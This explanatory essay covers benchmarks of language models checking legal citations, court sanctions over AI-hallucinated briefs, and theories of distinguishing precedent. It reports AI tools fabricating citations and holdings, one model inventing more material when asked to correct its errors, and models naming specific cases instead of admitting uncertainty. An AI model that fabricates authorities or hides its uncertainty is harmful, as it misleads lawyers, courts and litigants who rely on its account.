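The false entailment rate is the share of refuted and not-found claims that a model labels as supported. It equals 100% minus the model's recall as a checker. The table breaks this rate down by type of claim and also gives the share of correct labels for two of the distortions.

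| Model | Correct overall | Refuted claims marked supported | Not-found claims marked supported | Majority/dissent swaps labelled correctly | Phantom citations labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 86% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 88% | 86% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 98% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% | 89% | 81% |
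| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% | 77% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 77% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% | 93% | 24% |

All seven models accepted claims that the opinion didn't address more often than claims it contradicted, though for Gemini 3 Flash the two rates were almost equal. On average they accepted 15.4% of the not-found claims and 4.3% of the refuted ones. Llama, the oldest and weakest model, accounts for much of that difference. Without it, the average for not-found claims is 9.9%. The models labelled 97.8% of the supported claims correctly.

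Phantom citations gave Llama the most trouble, but they are among the easiest errors for ordinary software to catch, because a program can search the opinion for the name of the case. Some of the models' mistakes here are harmless. For a claim that the court distinguished a case it never mentioned, "refuted" is a sensible answer and would alert a lawyer just as well, but it counts as wrong because the answer key has "not found". The false entailment rate is therefore a better guide than accuracy to whether a bad claim would go unnoticed.

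### Who made the statement

Of PARCEL's distortions, swapping the majority and the dissent comes closest to testing whether a model can tell what a case holds. The claim can match a passage in the opinion almost word for word and still be false, because it attributes the dissent's words to the majority or the reverse. The models labelled 86% of these claims correctly on average, compared with 91% to 97% for the other three kinds of refuted claim.

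Higher overall accuracy did not always mean better accuracy on the swaps. Llama came last on the whole test but labelled 93% of the swaps correctly, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, which came first overall. Demir and Canbaz suggest that models have trouble tracking the role of each part of an opinion. But GLM-4.7 labelled 98% of the swaps correctly when given the whole opinion, so at least one model could do this well. A model given only a retrieved page may lack the heading that identifies the dissent, as in Verma's *Seckinger* example.

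### Comparing the two tests

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. In PARCEL, it caught 90% of the bad claims and rejected almost none of the supported ones. In Verma's court opinions, it caught 59% of the wrong pages and flagged 12% of the good citations. The choice of models therefore cannot fully explain the gap between the studies.

A large part of the difference comes from what makes an item bad. When Verma changes only the page, the claim is still true of the case, and a lawyer would just correct the number. In PARCEL, the claim is false or has no basis anywhere in the opinion. If a model can recall or guess what the casino case decided, it is more likely to accept the wrong page, but the same knowledge would help it reject a false claim about the case. Verma's swaps with another case from the same document are closer to PARCEL, because the cited authority normally doesn't support the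 claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 83% of those swaps, much closer to its 90% on PARCEL.

The claims also differ. Judges and lawyers wrote Verma's paragraphs, which can contain several statements and citations, so the model has to work out which statement the marked citation is for. PARCEL gives the model one short note. A model wrote the notes and usually made them false by altering one identifiable element, such as a name or an outcome. Lawyers may overstate a case more subtly, for example by leaving out a limit that the court mentioned only once. Notes with changed conditions imitate this, but Demir and Canbaz designed them to contradict the opinion explicitly, and models caught nearly all of them.

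PARCEL's answer key also has problems. Demir and Canbaz don't report that lawyers checked it, although they examined the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. One of these describes a case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion refers to the offence only by its number, section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. Demir and Canbaz accept that the description is legally accurate but mark it "not found" because the words are not in the text. That label is defensible under a strict rule that only the opinion counts, but a New York lawyer checking the citation would probably approve it and find a warning annoying.

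Gemini 3 Flash, the top scorer, is the only model that Demir and Canbaz name when describing how they built the dataset. If it misread an opinion when writing a "supported" claim, it might well misread it the same way when taking the test. Its two-point lead over Kimi K2 Thinking is therefore weak evidence that it is the better checker. But models from several other companies agreed with the answer key at least 90% of the time, so most of the labels are probably correct, or at least match a reading that the models share.

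### A dictum on the cited page

Suppose the waiver sentence in *Harlow* is on page 315, and a brief cites that page to show that a customer who signs a waiver has no claim. The citation is on point by Verma's standard, although the sentence is dictum. Verma lists binding force among the things that a yes/no label leaves out. The paper's glossary defines a holding as the determination or rule "for which a case is cited", which would make any dictum a holding once a lawyer cited it.

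A test that supplies only the cited page could not easily fix this, because that page might not show that Harlow signed nothing. PARCEL supplies the whole opinion, but none of its seven distortions presents a dictum as a holding. Some of the notes marked correct in its answer key might also present dicta as holdings, as some of CaseHOLD's parentheticals might.

One more distortion would test whether a model can tell a holding from dicta. Lawyers could pick statements they agree are dicta and write two notes for each that differ only in the first word. For *Harlow*, "noting that a customer who signs a waiver has no claim" would be labeled supported, and "holding that a customer who signs a waiver has no claim" would be labeled refuted. A model that accepted both notes would have found the statement without working out whether it was part of the holding.

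## Misstated holdings in filings, chatbots and research tools

PARCEL and Verma's test used citations that had been deliberately altered, so the bad ones were known in advance, which is not the case for a judge reading a brief. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, lawyers and people representing themselves have filed many documents that contain hallucinations, meaning material that a model has made up. Some of these are fabricated citations. Others are misstated authorities, where the cited decision is real but the filing misdescribes it. Looking up the decision in a database may only reassure the reader, because it exists.

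### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinations in filings. He started it in 2025 because he could find little data on the problem (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). On 19 October 2026 it listed 2,203 matters, and 933 of them (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the filer's point. By 23 November it listed 2,334, of which about 990 involved a misstated authority if the share had not changed.

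One filing can contain several types of error. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists seven misrepresented cases and ten fabricated ones in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case famous for the decisions that ChatGPT invented. Misstated authorities alone can also get a lawyer disciplined. A New York court publicly censured a lawyer in *Matter of Matos* in November 2025, and the only errors Charlotin lists there are three misrepresented cases.

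The number of cases fell during 2026, according to Robert, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. The decline suggests that the problem is easing, although the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in February that it "shows no sign of abating". The falling total could still hide a shift in the type of error, since a tool that searches a database is less likely to invent cases but can still misread the ones it finds.

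The database probably understates the share of misstated authorities. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the record includes only people who got caught and whose courts wrote about it. Misstated authorities are harder to catch than invented cases, so more of them probably go unrecorded. But lawyers overstated cases long before they had AI, so some of the 933 misstatements may not have come from AI.

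Coverage is uneven too. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that 1,116 of 1,600 entries came from the United States in June 2026. Charlotin told Robert that American court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) put the number of suspected and confirmed UK cases at 100 in October.

### Jakes v. Youngblood

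In May 2025, Duane Youngblood's lawyer asked a federal judge in Pennsylvania to dismiss a defamation suit by Thomas Dexter Jakes. The lawyer claimed in the brief that a Pennsylvania appeals court had "emphasized" in *Blackwell v. Eskin* (2007) that a plaintiff must show the precise defamatory content and origin of a statement, however upsetting it is. The citation gave a volume, a first page and a pinpoint page.

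*Who Checks the Citations?*, by Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson at Princeton University, uses this sentence as its example of a misrepresented case. *Blackwell* is a real case, but it contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words in a complaint.

CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, has a tool that finds a case from its citation. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that the tool shows whether a case exists but not whether it supports the point. *Blackwell* is a real case, so a lookup would not reveal the error. Searching for quoted words would not help either, because the brief's sentence about the case doesn't attribute any quotation to the court. Someone has to read the cited pages, notice that the rule is missing, and then read the rest of the opinion to confirm that it doesn't appear elsewhere.

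Other errors in the brief were easier to spot. It quoted the judge's own earlier opinion as calling the complaint "repetitive and heavy on rhetoric", a phrase he had not written. Jakes's lawyers also listed problems in their response. Youngblood's lawyer replied that a LexisNexis document analysis had found misquotations and unsupported citations in Jakes's brief. The judge checked that brief and found no fabricated quotations or misrepresented cases. Either the software was wrong or the lawyer had misdescribed its report.

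The judge found more of both faults in the reply. Libertarian Guide's *Whoever or Whatever Drafted the Briefs Signed and Filed by Blackburn* reprints parts of his decision, in which he called the lawyer's conduct "a clear ethical violation of the highest order". As the title suggests, he held the lawyer responsible without needing to decide whether a person or a machine had written the briefs.

### Removing the quotation marks

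In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a correction that made matters worse. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, complained to the judge that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and points of law. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

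Removing the quotation marks turned the false quotations into paraphrases, which made the errors harder to find. A reader can catch a false quotation within seconds by searching the cited opinion, but has to read the opinion to tell that a paraphrase is wrong.

The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required experienced lawyers to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training in AI ethics. He left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal and did not verify the authorities himself before filing. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of its safeguards.

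Asking the model to fix its own errors can also fail. In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a Louisiana lawyer had Claude draft a brief, and a law clerk found invented quotations in it. The lawyer then told Claude about the errors and relied on it to correct them, but according to the judge, Claude invented more material (Reason, *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff*).

### Sanctions and new rules

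Courts have punished misstated holdings as well as invented cases. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found "multiple misrepresentations of law" in briefs by a lawyer it had authorised to represent a defendant on appeal. It removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal after he admitted using AI, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court confirmed an opponent's complaint that a federal attorney had fabricated quotations and misrepresented what cases held.

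Penalties vary a lot. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations and holdings, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which the Seventh Circuit majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline for the penalty, but that delay, concealment and blaming others often affect it.

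Missing an error may also cost the opposing side money. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, 21 of the 23 case quotations in a California lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The court refused to award the other side its fees or costs because that side's lawyers had not reported the fake citations or even detected them, according to The Akron Legal News.

Rule-makers have started to write down the duty to check citations. The Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) requires anyone who signs a filing to represent that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June and also applies to people without lawyers, according to the National Law Review. It replaced varying local orders that required filers to disclose or certify their use of AI, as Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida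 Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026) explains. The new rule therefore covers false citations whether a person or an AI produced them.

The word "exist" clearly covers fabricated cases. "Accurately cited" is less clear. It must cover a wrong name or page number, but someone could argue that the *Blackwell* citation was accurate because the volume and page led to the right case. The Sixth Circuit avoided this ambiguity by telling lawyers to verify both the citations and the propositions in their briefs, as AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* reports. Lee, a barrister who compiles the UK list, separates the two duties in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, writing that the authority must exist and that "it must say what you claim it says".

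Legal publishers have also had to respond, because judges repeat false material when they discuss it. The *Mata* judge attached one of the invented decisions to his 2023 order. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake decision's full text, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within days, according to UNC Law Library. Both now put a warning on opinions that discuss such material. Lexis also plans to label the type of hallucination, including fictional holdings attributed to real cases. That label could stop a reader from relying on the false account of *Blackwell* repeated in the opinion that condemns it.

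### Asking a chatbot for a holding

Chatbots can misstate a holding when asked what a case decided. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues gave four language models the citation and year of a real case and asked for its main holding, without supplying the opinion. They did not have a correct answer for each case, so they asked twice and treated inconsistent answers as a sign of hallucination. This method gives only a minimum hallucination rate, because a model can repeat the same false holding.

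Liu and colleagues later showed that Dahl's consistency check had missed many wrong answers. They took one answer for each of 300 cases, preferring answers that had passed the check, and compared them with the opinions on Westlaw. Of the 300 answers, 115 had passed the check, but only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of the answers that passed were wrong.

All of those false holdings came with citations to real cases, so checking that the cases exist would not have caught any of them. The chatbot would also have repeated many of them if asked again. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rate can't be used to estimate that of current models, but a repeated answer is still weak evidence that a holding is correct.

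### Research tools that search first

Research tools from legal publishers usually search a collection of real cases before answering, which should prevent most fabricated citations. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several of these tools in 2024 and published the results in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They called an answer misgrounded if it cited a source that did not support its factual claim, and they counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. UNC Law Library puts the hallucination rate at 17% to 33%, depending on the tool.

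A chatbot's answer is misgrounded when the source it cites doesn't support it, and this can happen even when the answer is right. Suppose a lawyer asks whether an unseen notice protects a careless kennel in Westmark. A tool correctly answers that it doesn't, but cites a decision about how long kennels must keep vaccination records. If the lawyer copies both, she states the law correctly but cites a case that doesn't support her. Magesh's rate combines incorrect answers with misgrounded ones, so we can't tell from it how often a correct answer came with a citation that didn't support it.

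The tools and their advertising have changed since 2024. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin tracked vendors' claims about hallucinations and found that most vendors overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. Tools that search real cases can still misstate them. UNC Law Library cites *Farris*, from April 2026, as an example of the continuing problem.

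### Recalling citations from memory

A model without search has to remember which cases exist before it can describe them. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tests this memory with about 24,000 questions built from 1,000 recent US opinions. In the hardest tasks, the model reads a lawyer's question based on one of the opinions and has to name the authorities that the court cited. Sometimes it is given part of the list and has to complete it.

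The best of the 21 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100 at naming the authorities and 6.35 at completing the list. The marking is strict, because a model must give the exact volume, reporter and page, and gets no credit for a different case that supports the point equally well. Few lawyers could pass such a test without a database, so the low scores are less worrying than how rarely most of the models admitted uncertainty. For 20 of the 21, more than 94% of low-scoring answers on three tasks named a specific case or citation. Telling the models to abstain when unsure made such answers less common but did not make their citations more accurate.

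Another task in the same test seems closer to checking authorities. The model is given a legal scenario with a cited case and has to decide whether the case is the right one, and correct it if not. Scores were much higher on this task, but they are hard to trust. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a tiny model that scored 0.06 at naming authorities, got 90.8, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 70.4. The tiny model probably hasn't learned more case law. Perhaps some tendency, such as how readily it rejects a citation, happened to suit the questions or GPT-4o-mini's marking.

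Liu and colleagues ran a test that looks more like ordinary use. From court filings with known hallucinations, they worked out 92 prompts that might have produced them and gave these to eight versions of ChatGPT's free model. One prompt was for an objection, with supporting cases, to a ruling that a woman must pay court fees. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 versions were fabricated or paired a case name with another case's citation. The rate dropped to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

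That rise seems to conflict with Charlotin's view that better models explain the fall in court cases. But the experiment ends before 2026, when the fall began, and covers only free versions of ChatGPT. People may also be checking citations more often, or using tools that search. Neither set of figures measures how often models misstate real cases. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as good if the case existed and the name matched.

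Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other courts, while the median for one GPT-4o version was 105. An obscure case may suit the argument better, but a judge is less likely to know its holding and notice if it is misstated.

### Five kinds of planted error

To find out whether AI can catch these errors, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short passages. They took 1,000 of them from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half. The other 300 are the holdings from Dahl's experiment, each with its citation. The five types of error are:

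- **Non-existent citation:** the volume, reporter and page lead to no case. For example, they replaced a real citation with one to a reporter that does not exist.
- **Mismatched name:** the citation leads to a real case with a different name. *Cinel v. Connick* became *Boone v. Vinson*, with the same volume and page.
- **Wrong page:** only the pinpoint changes, for example from 514 to 511.
- **Misquotation:** one or two words in a quotation change but the meaning stays the same. In one, "falls within" became "resides within".
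- **Misrepresented content:** the case is real but the claim about it is false. One passage had correctly said that a court treats US parole commissioners in a certain way when they act under a particular statute. The altered version replaced the statute with the Eighth Amendment.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can find only non-existent citations and mismatched names. A checker needs the text of the opinion to find the other three kinds of error.

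Liu and colleagues therefore gave the models tools and let them work as agents, which could take a series of actions before answering. Their agent first lists every citation, quotation and claimed holding in a passage and marks each one as correct, hallucinated or pending. At each step it chooses an action, such as looking up a citation on CourtListener, searching the web or searching inside an opinion it has already found. It then updates the list, and it can take up to 30 steps per passage. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent program, running Claude Opus 4.8 with access to CourtListener and the web.

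The table gives recall for each type of error. The last row gives precision, which is the share of a checker's warnings that are correct.

| Type of error | GPT-5 in the Princeton agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
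| **All errors** | **84.4%** | **62.8%** |
| **Precision** | **40.8%** | **76.1%** |

Without the tools, GPT-5's recall was only 58.2%. In the Princeton agent, it used a larger share of its steps than any other model to search and read opinions it had already found, which probably explains its better results on quotations and content. Qwen3-8B, a small model, used nearly half its steps to look up citations and caught only 45.8% of the misrepresentations.

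Some of GPT-5's misses had little to do with reading law. In more than a third of its misses, the agent ran out of steps before checking the citation. It often wasted steps repeating searches that had already failed. Another 31% came from reliability problems, such as stopping early or giving the answer in the wrong format. A higher step limit and better software might fix many of these misses without a better model. Both companies have since released stronger models.

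### More catches, more false alarms

GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code but also raised far more false alarms, which a lawyer would have to look into. The rates in the table imply that, on passages with 100 planted errors, GPT-5 would find about 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about 63 and raise about 20.

That might be worthwhile for a single important brief, but less so for a court clerk who screens hundreds. Precision would also be lower on real briefs than on the test, where about a quarter of the citations contain an error. If errors were a tenth as common and the number of false alarms stayed the same, about one in 15 of GPT-5's warnings would be correct, and about one in four of Claude Code's.

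The two systems differ in their instructions and software as well as their models, so we can't tell which model is better at reading cases. We also can't tell how many of the false alarms concern holdings. The models did not have to name the type of error when they marked suspicious text, so Liu and colleagues could calculate precision only for all types together.

Some of the false alarms may be real errors in the briefs. Liu and colleagues initially assumed that the original briefs were correct, but then found more than ten human errors among GPT-5's supposed mistakes. One brief, for example, cited volume 216 of a reporter instead of 276. Their systematic review covered only non-existent citations, mismatched names and misquotations, so if a lawyer in 2015 overstated what a case held and GPT-5 flagged it, the test probably still counts that as a false alarm.

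The figure for misrepresented content also mixes two kinds of material. The dataset has 416 such errors, and about 258 of them are false holdings from Dahl's experiment. Each of those is a sentence or so about one case, and 86% of the passages from that experiment are wrong, so a checker could do well on them by marking every one as wrong. The remaining errors are changes that another language model made to claims in real briefs. A senior expert reviewed 40 of the misrepresentation labels and agreed with 95% of them.

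Neither kind was designed to separate holdings from dicta. An agent that searched *Harlow* would find the waiver sentence and might accept a brief's claim that it was the holding. The test's definition of misrepresented content would cover such a claim, but the way Liu and colleagues made the false claims doesn't ensure that the test includes any like it.

### Missing pages and missing cases

Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch, partly because the agents often could not see the page numbers. The numbers come from printed reporters, and free online copies of an opinion may omit them. If a brief cites page 311 of *Harlow* for the rule on page 314, an agent with an unpaginated copy can find the rule but cannot tell that the cited page is wrong. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers.

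This lack of access can't fully explain GPT-5's misses, although Liu and colleagues blame it, and not the model's ability, in their Princeton article. Verma's models missed many wrong pages even when given the cited page. In the Princeton agent, which gave every model the same tools, GPT-5 caught 52.8% of the wrong pages and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 18.9%.

Some opinions are missing from the free databases. Of the 27,949 distinct citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from briefs, about 10% were not on CourtListener. Most of these used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. The test set contains 132 such citations, all of them correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinations, apparently because it treated a failed lookup as proof that the case did not exist. GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed 40 of the citations by other means, such as finding a record of the court proceedings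 or a later opinion citing the case.

Those methods can show that a case wrongly flagged as fake is real. They are much less useful for catching a misstated authority, because a record that a case took place does not show what the court held, and a later court's description may be incomplete or wrong. Liu and colleagues also left every citation missing from CourtListener unaltered, so their test does not measure whether an agent can catch a false claim about one of those cases. Recall on real filings could therefore be lower.

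Paying for access solves part of the problem, but commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a single query, according to *Who Checks the Citations?*, and the federal courts' own system charges by the page. People without lawyers, who file most of the documents in Charlotin's database, are the least able to pay. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". But CanLII did not allow automated agents when Liu and colleagues wrote. Canadians without lawyers could easily check whether a case exists, but they would have to read the decision unaided to find out whether a chatbot had misstated it.

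## When a court may distinguish a precedent

A lawyer can cite a real case correctly, for exactly what it held, and still lose the point because the judge distinguishes it. Even a trial judge can distinguish a decision of the highest court, which she has no power to overrule. There has to be some limit on this, because no two disputes are alike in every respect, and a judge who could rely on any difference would never have to follow a precedent.

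### A cat and a phone call

Suppose Osei leaves his cat at another Westmark kennel, which has the same notice on its office wall as the kennel in *Harlow*. He pays and never looks at the wall. A worker carelessly leaves a gate open and a car hits the cat. Osei sues and cites *Harlow*. But when he booked by phone, the receptionist told him that owners left their animals at their own risk, and he said that was fine.

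Osei had not seen the notice, so his case falls within the holding of *Harlow* as lawyers would usually state it. It differs from *Harlow* in two ways. The first is that he owns a cat rather than a dog. This makes no legal difference, because the court reasoned that a customer cannot agree to terms she does not know about, which applies equally to cat and dog owners.

The phone call matters because Osei knew the terms and agreed to them. The trial judge could therefore rule for the kennel under a narrower rule, that a notice gives no protection if the customer has neither seen it nor heard its terms. Harlow would still win under that rule. The remark in *Harlow* about signed waivers is only dictum, but it also suggests the court thought a customer's agreement could change the result.

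The judge could not rule for the kennel merely because its notice hung in plain view, since the notice in *Harlow* did too and the kennel there lost. Relying on that fact would amount to adopting the dissent.

Stevens (2020) writes in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* that a court must either follow an applicable precedent or find a good enough reason to distinguish it. Legal theorists disagree about what makes a reason good enough, largely because they disagree about what a precedent is.

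### Rules that later courts may narrow

Many lawyers would say that *Harlow* laid down a rule and that Osei's judge added an exception. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential version of this view in 1979, building on Simpson's work. Raz held that a later court may change the rule in an earlier case only by adding restrictions, so that the rule covers fewer cases. The new rule must also produce the same result in the earlier case and in any other case that relied on the old rule.

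Here is how three possible revisions of the *Harlow* rule would fare:

- *An unseen notice does not protect a careless kennel, unless the customer learned its terms in some other way.* This meets both conditions.
- *No notice protects a careless kennel.* This fails the first condition, because it also covers customers who read the notice.
- *An unseen notice does not protect a careless kennel if the notice is behind a door.* This fails the second. Harlow's notice was on the open wall, so the revised rule no longer explains why she won.

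The best argument for Raz's view is that it explains how judges can develop the law and still have a duty to follow it. Simpson had called this a paradox, since a rule that changes from case to case hardly seems to be a rule. Under the two conditions, a judge who dislikes *Harlow* can only narrow it and must leave its result standing.

Raz's account needs a reason for these two conditions, which stop a judge from widening or replacing a rule even if she thinks she can improve it. It is also odd that a trial judge should have any power to amend a rule made by a supreme court. Grant Lamond, a legal philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on precedent, adds that lawyers do not think of distinguishing as changing the law. They would say that the law before Osei's case already had room for such an exception, although nobody had stated it.

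Theorists have tried to make the power to distinguish less strange by limiting it. Raz considered allowing later courts to make only the changes that the earlier court would have made. Frederick Schauer proposed a presumption against distinguishing. Lamond replies that courts don't consistently observe either limit. McBride (2018) argues in *No Reasons* that Lamond's account of Raz is inaccurate in important ways, so some of Lamond's criticisms may not apply to Raz's view.

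### Rules that bind as stated

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, two American legal theorists, agree that precedents lay down rules but think that a rule must bind as the court stated it. On their view, if Osei's case falls within the rule in *Harlow*, the trial judge has to rule for Osei. Adding an exception would overrule part of the rule, and only a court with the power to overrule *Harlow* may do that.

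They have a good argument from the purpose of rules. People make rules to settle a whole class of disputes in advance, despite the differences between them. A kennel owner who asks a lawyer about *Harlow* wants to know what will happen in the next case. If any trial judge in Westmark may add an exception, the lawyer can't say with much confidence. A firm rule will sometimes produce a bad result, but people have to accept that if they want to be able to predict how courts will rule.

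The main objection is that common law courts do not work like this. Law students learn early that cases are "distinguishable", and Lamond says that anyone who thought the law consisted only of the holdings courts had stated would not be a competent common lawyer. An older objection comes from Aristotle, who wrote that laws must be general and will therefore be wrong in some cases the lawmaker did not foresee. He compared a good correction to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

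Alexander and Sherwin could answer that they are explaining what it takes to follow a rule, and that judges who distinguish freely are not following one. That may be right, but under their theory trial judges may never distinguish a precedent, though they do so every week. The theory is therefore not much help to a lawyer who has to predict whether a trial judge will distinguish one. It also depends heavily on the wording of the rule, and most opinions have no official wording of the rule.

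### Decisions about which reasons are stronger

Lamond argues that precedents are not rules, and that assuming they are distorts our understanding of how precedent works ("Do Precedents Create Rules?", 2005, quoted in barnoldlaw's *Rules and Precedents*, 2024). In his view, a court decides which side has the stronger reasons on the facts before it, and later courts must treat that decision as correct.

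In *Harlow*, the court decided that the customer's ignorance of the notice was reason enough to make a careless kennel pay, and that the notice's position on the wall did not outweigh it. *Harlow* involved no phone call, so the judge in Osei's case can find that the call changes the outcome without implying that the *Harlow* court was wrong.

Lamond's account makes distinguishing look natural, which is the best argument for it. On this account, judges are also recording everything they weighed, which explains why they describe the facts at length even though few end up in the holding, and why they take so little trouble over the holding's exact wording.

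The account has more difficulty with a judge who thinks *Harlow* was wrong. She believes the kennel had the stronger reasons even in that case, so she might use the fact that the animal is now a cat to rule for the kennel. Lamond answers that she must ask whether the new fact makes the case against the customer stronger than it was in *Harlow*. A cat gives the kennel no better argument than a dog, so she must follow *Harlow*.

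Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons. The comparison is easy in the case of the cat, but it is harder if a charity runs the kennel. Some lawyers would say that this strengthens the kennel's case and others that it changes nothing, and Lamond's test does not settle which of them is right.

### Cases as lists of factors

The philosopher John Horty has turned Lamond's idea into a precise model, using a device from research on artificial intelligence and law. A factor is a type of fact that tends to favour one side. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, define a case as a set of factors together with the side that won. Five factors are enough for the kennel disputes:

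| Factor | Favours |
|---|---|
| **Paid:** the customer paid for the animal's stay. | Customer |
| **Careless:** a worker was careless. | Customer |
| **Unseen:** the customer had not seen the notice. | Customer |
| **Posted:** the notice was in plain view. | Kennel |
| **Told:** the kennel told the customer the terms and the customer agreed. | Kennel |

*Harlow* has the first four factors, and the customer won. The animal's species is not on the list because it favours neither side.

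The simplest model of precedent, the result model, ignores what the court said and looks only at the factors and the winner. Call the winner's factors in the precedent W and the loser's L. Call the same two sides' factors in the new case W′ and L′. The precedent binds the new court if:

1. the new case has every factor that the winner had (W ⊆ W′), and
2. the new case has no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked (L′ ⊆ L).

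If both are true, the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one was. A court that accepts the old decision as correct can hardly rule the other way.

Horty's reason model also uses the court's stated reason, R, which consists of some or all of the winner's factors. In deciding the case, the court ranked R above all of the loser's factors combined. The court in *Harlow* did not mention payment. R there is *careless* and *unseen*, and the court ranked those two together above *posted*.

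A later court that rules for the other side must state a reason, R′, made up of that side's factors. This ranks R′ above all the opposing side's factors in the new case. That ranking contradicts the precedent's if all of R is present in the new case (R ⊆ W′) and all of R′ was present in the old one (R′ ⊆ L), because the precedent ranked R above R′. When R is present, the court can avoid the contradiction only by including in R′ at least one factor that the precedent lacked. If the new case has no such factor, the court must follow the precedent.

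The two models share the second condition but differ on the first. The result model requires all the factors that favored the winner, while the reason model requires only those in the stated reason.

### A kennel that charges nothing

A third case shows the difference. Bray's dog spends a free trial night at a kennel and is hurt because a worker is careless. Bray had not seen the notice on the wall, and nobody had told her the terms.

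| Case | Customer's factors | Kennel's factors | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harlow* (the precedent) | Paid, careless, unseen | Posted | Customer won | Customer won because of *careless* and *unseen* |
| Osei | Paid, careless, unseen | Posted, told | The court may rule for either side | The court may rule for the kennel if its reason includes *told* |
| Bray | Careless, unseen | Posted | The court may rule for either side | The court must rule for the customer |

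On the result model, *Harlow* does not settle Bray's case. Harlow paid and Bray did not, so Bray's case is slightly weaker and might lose. On the reason model, payment is irrelevant, because the Westmark court treated carelessness and an unseen notice as sufficient reason without it. The kennel's only factor is *posted*. To rule for the kennel, the judge would have to rank *posted* above *careless* and *unseen*, which would reverse the ranking in *Harlow*.

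The result model is attractive because it is cautious. The *Harlow* judges never had to consider a free stay, and might have hesitated if they had. But the result model makes the court's explanation irrelevant to what binds later courts, and lawyers usually take the holding from the ruling the court made. The reason model is closer to that practice.

Both answers depend on the list of factors. If the list included "the stay was free" as a factor for the kennel, Bray's case would contain a new factor on that side, and the judge could distinguish *Harlow* under either model. Whoever writes the list therefore makes an important legal judgement before the formal test begins. The models also determine only what a court may do, so they allow Osei's judge to rule for the kennel without determining whether she should.

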